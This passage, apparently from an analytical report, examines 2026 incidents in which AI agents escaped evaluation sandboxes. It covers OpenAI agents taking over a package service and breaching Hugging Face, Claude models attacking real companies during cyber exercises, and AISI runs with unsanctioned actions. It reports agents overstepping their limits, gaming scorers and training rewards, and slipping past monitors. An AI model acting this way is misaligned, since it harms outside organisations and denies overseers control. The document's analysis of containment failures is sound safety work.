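Anthropic cannot say whether suspicion made the models more careful or whether training produced both traits. But the published figures limit how much openly expressed suspicion can explain. The least favourable combination for a recent model is misaligned use in 1.6% of all scenarios and suspicion in 67%. If every case of misaligned use happened in the 33% of scenarios where the model expressed no suspicion, the rate in those scenarios would be 1.6% divided by 0.33, or just under 5%, which is still well below the earlier models'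 overall rates of 12.7% and 25.8%.

The calculation does not cover suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison, a software developer and writer, Anthropic declined to report full results from three groups of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had often written that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of this when it did not write it. If the same is true in Siren, 67% is a minimum, and the true rate of misaligned use among models that suspect nothing could be higher than 5%.

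Suspicion could also distort the results in the opposite direction. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей*, O'Rahilly said that other experiments at the company had unexpectedly suggested that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in crossing a boundary. Anthropic's simulated replay of one of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents was consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and when they did, they had first described the setting as simulated.

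A model's suspicion that it is being tested might make the results look too reassuring or too alarming, and the effect may differ between models. Readers therefore cannot correct for it simply by adding a safety margin to a low escape rate.

Clues that a model is being tested are difficult to remove. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may well work out that it is in a test. AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation to be the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, though it says the model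 could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### From test rates to real agents

Every Siren scenario contains an easy way out and a reason to take it, and most real tasks have neither. So even if no model ever suspected a test, Siren's percentages would not estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use, and Anthropic says so. To estimate that, a company would also need to know how often its sandboxes have such flaws and how often the work gives an agent a reason to use them.

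Suppose a company runs its agents a million times, and in one run in 1,000 the sandbox has an obvious flaw and the task gives the agent a reason to use it. If agents reach outside in 30% of those 1,000 runs, there will be 300 incidents. A good system prompt that lowers the rate to 2% would prevent 280 of them and leave 20. If the company also checked its sandboxes so that only one run in 100,000 had such a flaw, the expected number of incidents would fall from 20 to 0.2.

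Comparisons between models also need caution because a scenario that tempts one model may not tempt another. Anthropic warns about this in a different set of tests, for which researchers deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted the details to the models they were working with. If another model then scores better, that may be partly because the researchers did not find the version of the scenario that would have tempted it. Siren uses the same scenarios for every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a text that tempts Mythos 5 may be the wrong one for Mythos 5.2.

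Records of real work can supplement the artificial tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's review of its own evaluations. In those run inside its sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox. Models therefore use accidental holes as well as planted ones like those in Siren. Anthropic is repairing the misconfigurations and has moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation.

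The most reassuring result in Siren is the 0% misaligned use for five models when all the remedies were used together. If Anthropic ran 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18%, with 95% confidence. But the scenarios are not fully independent, because they are variations on 26 sandboxes. If the outcome depended only on the sandbox, there would be 26 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 11%. The real limit is probably much closer to 0.18%, since the wording of the task clearly affects what models do. Both limits assume that the classifier works as well on new scenarios as on the ones Anthropic used to tune it.

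Such experiments can therefore show that a remedy makes attempts much rarer, but not that attempts have stopped. Anthropic treats the remedies as a supplement to a correctly configured and repaired sandbox. It now runs Siren on new models and considers the results when deciding whether to release them. Siren should catch a model that behaves as Mythos 5 did, but it is less likely to catch one that misbehaves in a new way, because Siren's flaws are all known and its temptations are ones that people or Claude thought of. AISI found information from past incidents valuable for testing GPT-6 Astra, but it regards detecting failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

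## The OpenAI and Hugging Face case: an enforced boundary with one permitted service

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI intended the test's sandbox to be secure, unlike Siren's sandboxes, which have deliberate holes. Its engineers had restricted the agents' network access in software rather than relying on telling them to stay offline. The only exception was a service that supplied software packages, and the agents escaped through it.

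### The boundary and its exception

According to OpenAI's technical report, many runs were supposed to have no internet access. The agents still needed packages, which are ready-made software components, but OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package sites directly. It therefore hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them on.

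This follows the usual advice to block everything except what the work requires. But it was safe only if four things were true:

- The package service would do nothing for an agent except supply packages.
- Agents in separate containers could not affect one another.
- If the boundary failed, somebody would notice and stop the run.
- An agent that could not finish its task would give up.

The package service had its own internet connection, so it was part of the trusted computing base for the network limit. Any flaw that let an agent misuse that connection would defeat that limit, however well the container worked.

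### From the first probes to the intrusion

The earliest stray file that OpenAI has found in the package service dates from 20 April 2026. The first probe with a known purpose came on 8 May. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't reach, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed but left a file behind.

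On 12 May an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in the service asking other agents for it, although it thought this was unlikely to work. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an internal team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

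On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until the volume of traffic brought the service down late on 4 July.

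Staff responded more strongly to the outage. They found signs of the takeover on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The repair worked for less than two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through it again by exploiting another previously unknown flaw. The message board was back the same day.

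On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service. The network rule still held after the isolation failed, but the exception for the package service made the rule ineffective.

Agents then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Agents can make thousands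 of failed attempts with little effort, so a defence that stops most of them may still not be enough.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found that their agents held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack.

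Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Their route included a flaw in the operating system. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server without fixing that flaw, which had been public for weeks.

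### Why the agents kept trying

In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks unintentionally have no honest solution because their flaws cannot be exploited in this way.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 213 tasks in total, including about 15 of the 700 solved ones.

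Judging by the figures, agents with a workable task seem to have had little reason to use the board, but this doesn't establish that impossible tasks alone caused the probing. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when it allowed them more reasoning, and it allowed some agents far more than its customers can use. An agent with an impossible task is likely to use more of its allowance, so the effects of the task and the extra reasoning are hard to separate.

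Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, the agent had to give a post a particular time, but its interface had no setting for this. It obtained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the incident, an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to what the model did in July. This caution is reasonable because nobody has retrained the model without them.

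The agents' immediate aim is less clear. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and hoped to find out more at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not improve their scores.

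On either account, the agents crossed the boundary to get a test result. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told readers of the company's report that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Agents that avoid needless damage can still cause a serious breach if they treat another company's systems as a source of clues.

Only a small share of agents took part. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands, of which roughly 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack, or 3.5% if there were only 20,000 agents. These counts are approximate because METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Some agents read the board and declined to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another hesitated over harming an outside company, but went ahead after a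 different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

### What a stricter boundary would have prevented

The live package service was the most direct failure. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that agents could get packages without the service by asking people or other agents outside the sandbox to place them in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests often use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

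Under that arrangement, a flaw in the package software would not have given the agents a connection to misuse, and they would have had nowhere to leave notes. The arrangement would very probably have prevented the July intrusion, at least by the route the agents took. It would also have caused delays, because agents in large training runs often ask for packages that nobody has prepared. Whoever fetches the packages would also need to be harder to manipulate than the service.

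A stronger sandbox alone would not have been enough, because an agent in a perfect micro-VM could still have used the package service. The Stack describes a talk on 1 July in which an OpenAI engineer recommended micro-VMs and warned that an overzealous model might try to take over its machine. OpenAI's later report shows that agents had taken control of the surrounding virtual machine on 9 July, and that the company made micro-VMs compulsory in that environment only after the incident. The Stack's conclusion that the sandbox design was not the problem was therefore too generous.

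Shared credentials were a separate failure. Many runs used the same login for the package service, and agents could use it to leave notes without exploiting any flaw. This broke the rule of least privilege, because an agent that only has to download packages doesn't need write access. The takeover on 26 June also started from this login.

Giving each run its own download-only login would have prevented the first message board, but probably not the one in July, because OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login by then and agents found a way to leave messages without it. METR notes that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. A stricter reading of the principle would treat all other runs as part of the outside world and give every run its own copy of the service. An agent working alone might still have escaped, but it could not have used what hundreds of others had discovered.

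Clearing the board on 5 July did not undo its effects either. The main research model had been in training while the board and the internet access existed, so its agents may have kept the habit even though they had lost the notes. This makes a leak between training runs harder to repair than an ordinary security breach, because replacing the server does not retrain the model.

The human response failed at several points. The people who led the July response did not know about the message board that an internal team had seen in May, and the on-call team in June knew about it but let the run continue. A principle that covers only the boundaries themselves does not address these failures. A stricter version would require the system to stop a run automatically when an agent crosses a boundary, and to keep it stopped until someone has shown that the boundary holds again. If OpenAI had applied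 that rule in May or June, it would have stopped the runs weeks before the intrusion.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If staff also saw the earlier takeover as mainly a security problem, closing the known routes would have seemed a sensible fix. But OpenAI's own agents had carried out the takeover, and the company was about to launch more of them on the same impossible tasks. The commentator thezvi, in *What Happened*, calls the decision to let the models continue "utterly insane". That is easier to say with hindsight, although staff already knew that agents had taken over the service.

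On 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, so a simple test of the repair might have been misleading. Anderson's 1972 warning applies because a failed attempt doesn't show that no other route exists.

A sound boundary would have contained the agents, though no boundary would have changed their disposition to keep going. That disposition explains why a flaw in the package service led to so many attempts. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. The prompt and software in OpenAI's product would also have helped, given the hundredfold reduction it later measured, but tests of maximal capability usually leave them out.

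Removing the impossible tasks would have taken less effort than any of these other precautions. It would not have made the sandbox secure, but it would have taken away much of the incentive to get around it. OpenAI says that faults in its infrastructure and the size of its training runs make it hard to guarantee that every task has a proper solution.

### Would the later monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

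OpenAI claims that the monitors it now uses, which read models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly, and OpenAI reports that the monitors were very effective when it ran them on records of the incident.

However, this did not test the monitors on unfamiliar behaviour, because OpenAI had used what it learned during the investigation to make them better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. The classifier in the Siren tests had a similar advantage. OpenAI also hasn't published how often the monitors raise false alarms. If they flag many harmless runs, staff may have trouble picking out the dangerous one.

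OpenAI had already received warnings much earlier than the one it describes.

| Warning | Time before the intrusion of 11 July | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees the board and forbidden internet access, around 26 May | About 46 days | The leaders of the July response did not know of the board |
| Network alert, 27 June | 14 days | On-call staff let the run continue |
| Alert after the outage, 5 July | 6 days | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
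| Alert that the current monitors would have raised, according to OpenAI | More than 1 day | Unknown |

An extra alarm would have helped only if people had acted on it. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, a day's notice would give people more than enough time to act.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Under the rule, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the theft. But the staff did not yet know which runs had caused the alert, so they would also have needed the tools that OpenAI is now building to stop whole groups of tests. The company is also working on shutting down tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

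Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss its real aims. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic, which found that the reasoning does not always reflect those aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knows this and designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

An agent might also avoid the monitor altogether, because a monitor, like a sandbox, depends on software that may have flaws. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have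 not verified this.

OpenAI's claim is therefore credible as a statement about detection, but it doesn't establish that the company would have prevented the breach.

### The escape of 20 September and the pause

OpenAI's revised controls soon failed in a different place. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network filter and reached an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* attributes the gap to a configuration error, whereas the July failure involved unknown software flaws.

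Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach it. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The September environment was closer to Keirstead's recommendation than the July one because it supplied stored material instead of relying on a live service. This improvement could not help while another part of the network remained open. Engineers have to look for every route out of a sandbox, because the obvious exception may not be the only one.

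California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If this account is right, the detection seems to have worked better than the response, which would have taken far longer than the half hour OpenAI's new rule allows for a severe alert. The delay would also support the view that a monitor needs an automatic stop.

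No court has tested these claims. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, although it had made only 27 public. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* adds that California's attorney general considers the Hugging Face attack foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. The warnings in May and June lend this view some support, though a court would have to decide what the company knew and when.

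During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, which allowed them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security risk, but had not released a new version, so a company that installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

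The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports an experiment in which agents passed information between isolated environments without a network connection or shared writable files. Lampson's covert channels therefore matter in practice when many agents run on the same hardware, because an agent in another sandbox can act as the receiver, which a lone agent would not have.

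OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It says it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, or routes that the monitors would detect but staff might close too late.

The company now believes that frontier models should train without any internet access, using stored web pages instead. This policy is much closer to the strict reading than the July arrangement was. But every agent can still reach the software that supplies the stored pages, so that software needs the scrutiny that the package service did not get.

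## Tests where the boundary was only stated, or was absent

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a real network restriction to reach Hugging Face. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without having to defeat one, because the limit on their internet access was only stated in the prompt. AISI's tests that same summer had no such limit, even a stated one, because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access.

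### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet when they should have been offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three cases within two days. The cases involved six runs, four of them against the same company.

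As in ExploitGym, the models had to retrieve a flag, this time by breaking into a machine on a practice network. Anthropic's prompts told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. But a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the live internet, so their isolation was stated but not enforced. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, knew this, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.

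Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had almost the same name, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

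The earliest of these cases dates from April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three to four months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. The first search also missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

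Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk independently, a developer who watched 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But four of the six runs came from a single exercise, so the risk was probably concentrated in a few exercises and much lower in the rest. A developer who sampled only the lower-risk exercises could have watched far more than 3,000 runs without seeing anything wrong.

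### How the models reacted to signs of a real target

All four models met evidence that they had left the exercise, but they interpreted it differently.

| Model | How it read the evidence | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Tried to give up eight times, could not, and continued until its computing allowance ran out |
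| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet and explained them away | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then recognised a real company | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it wanted more tests before concluding that.

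Later tests showed that a single good outcome had made the model look more restrained than it was. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Even if it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within a hundred would be only about 43%.

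The early Opus 4.6 differs from the other cases because it tried to give up on an exercise it had accidentally made impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's test software disabled its command for ending the task. Anthropic also tested whether a working exit helped the research model, whose target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. In the replays, researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. It did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, after it had begun questioning whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. A way to stop is therefore worth providing, and it works best if the agent has it before it starts looking for alternatives.

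### Why the diagnosis changed

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It had told the models in its prompts that they were offline, so mistaking real systems for simulated ones was arguably reasonable. The company pointed out that running such tests without its usual safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model.

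By 31 August, Anthropic had also blamed two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in the way that lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In its September assessment, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

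The strongest evidence for motivated reasoning concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result the model had seen during the incident to a separate copy of it. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it had stopped doing so in the middle of its task.

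Getting the model to acknowledge that its target might be real did not reliably change its behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. A direct statement that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

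Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Evidence that it lacked permission reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company, from about 69% to 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the user prohibited it. In most of that 23%, the model only read information.

The two diagnoses are compatible because the harm required both an open route to the internet and a model willing to use it against strangers. Closing the route would have prevented all four cases, as Anthropic still believed in September. A model that checked whether it had permission, and stopped when it had none, would have prevented them too. But closing a route makes only that environment safe, and a reckless model will still be reckless in the next one. Mythos 5 was also behind most of the unsanctioned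 actions at AISI, where the internet access was deliberate.

Anthropic's July explanation is still partly convincing. Most of its models' training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure has some reason to guess it is in another one. Being told it is offline strengthens that guess. A false description of the environment can therefore do more harm than no description, because it gives the model a reason to dismiss what it sees.

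Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with early exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The company feared these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. It chose that version, which had done slightly worse on alignment tests, and now calls the choice a mistake. A laboratory that relies on a model's restraint also relies on decisions like this one, made for reasons unrelated to containment.

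The replays also suggest why better wording in the prompt would have been only a partial remedy. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

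Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions during the incident, so an instruction at the start would have come long before most of them. The comparison is not exact, because the replays began when the model was already on a harmful course, and an instruction at the start might have kept it from taking that course. But a stated limit that loses more than half its effect in three turns is a weak safeguard for an agent that works for a day.

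### One supplier, several tests

All four cases came from exercises built by Irregular, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The failures were not independent. The early Opus 4.6 found a route to the internet in January, and the research model used the same route months later. If anyone had noticed the January case at the time, closing that route might have prevented the later one.

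Laboratories use outside testers partly to get an independent judgement, and Anthropic also values the variety of exercises they can offer. But a tester that is independent of the laboratories may still expose several of them to the same mistake. Suppose four laboratories each have a 5% chance of using an environment with a hidden route to the internet. If they use separate suppliers whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four are exposed is about 1 in 160,000. If they all use the same environment from the same supplier, the chance is 5%.

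The average number of exposed laboratories is the same in both cases, so sharing a supplier does not by itself create more mistakes. It does make mistakes occur together, and it weakens the reassurance one laboratory can take from another's clean record. Sharing a supplier could also speed up repairs, because a supplier that hears about a fault from one customer can correct it for all of them. That benefit depends on customers looking for faults and reporting them, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

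AISI found a related problem on a smaller scale when it tested seven models in one exercise under the same rules on internet access. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model both went beyond what the testers had intended. Neither developer could have discovered the problem by examining its own test environments.

### AISI's runs with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems.

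Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

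| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run could make misconduct in the next more likely.

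In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also contributed to the behaviour by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's July test. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The virtual machines worked, and no agent tried to break out of one or attack AISI's systems. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the agents reached the outside world through a connection they had permission to use. AISI nevertheless concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This principle is sound, but it helps only once somebody has decided where the boundary should be, and AISI had enforced one around its own systems but not between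 the agents and the public.

If the agents needed the internet only to download tools, AISI could have allowed downloads and blocked messages, new accounts and proposed changes to other people's code. That would probably have prevented the most serious actions. The control would have had to distinguish reading from posting. A list of approved addresses could not have done this for GitHub, where the agent proposed its code, because GitHub supplies software and accepts contributions at the same address.

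The principle does not cover actions that the task requires. An agent whose job is to contribute to open-source projects must be able to propose code, and a network rule cannot distinguish an honest contribution from a malicious one. Safety then depends on the model's conduct, on monitoring, and on whoever receives the result. AISI accepts that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier there would reliably stop a more capable agent.

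Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases that the company found later, in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and reports minimal impact. Some were mistakes. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final submission of a form, submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Software that blocked the final submission would have prevented this regardless of what the model expected.

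Minor cases can be just as hard to notice. The false police tip was submitted on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had filtered it out as spam but called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's wider search had ruled out further cases as serious as the original four, but there could still have been many less serious ones.

AISI found its own problem much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had already been active for up to three days. Nobody was watching the exercise itself, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

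### Repairs to outside testing

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules, which apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside.
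- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are in scope, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
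- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

The check before each evaluation most directly addresses the original failure. Trying to connect to an outside address from the exercise machine would probably have revealed the open route. But a supplier's promise to check is also a kind of stated limit, and the four cases began with a misunderstanding between two companies. A laboratory can avoid relying on that promise by running the check itself or seeing the result before the test starts.

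Live monitoring is harder to assess. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but nobody has yet shown how well they detect unfamiliar behaviour. The company also tried older safeguards on the first three cases. One of these, the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the research model's conduct looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

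A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. A monitor may therefore need to judge actions both with and without the model's reasoning.

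AISI is similarly adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, monitoring runs as they happen, and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved.

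METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is limited evidence, since Anthropic's first scan missed a case. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently.

These repairs reduce what the tests can measure, because an exercise without the internet is less realistic and some evaluations do not work offline. In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

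## Experience from agents in daily use

Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests, where developers can cut off internet access if they accept less realism. Product designers have less freedom because customers want agents to work on their files and accounts. Anthropic has built three agent products for different users, and in May 2026 it reported both failures and successes with them.

### Three products and their users

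| Product | Intended user | Where the agent's code runs | What the user has to judge | What a harmful action could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat website | General public | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | Little beyond that session |
| Claude Code | Software developers | The developer's computer, in a light sandbox | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | The project folder |
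| Cowork | Office workers | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Which folders and services to connect | Those folders and services |

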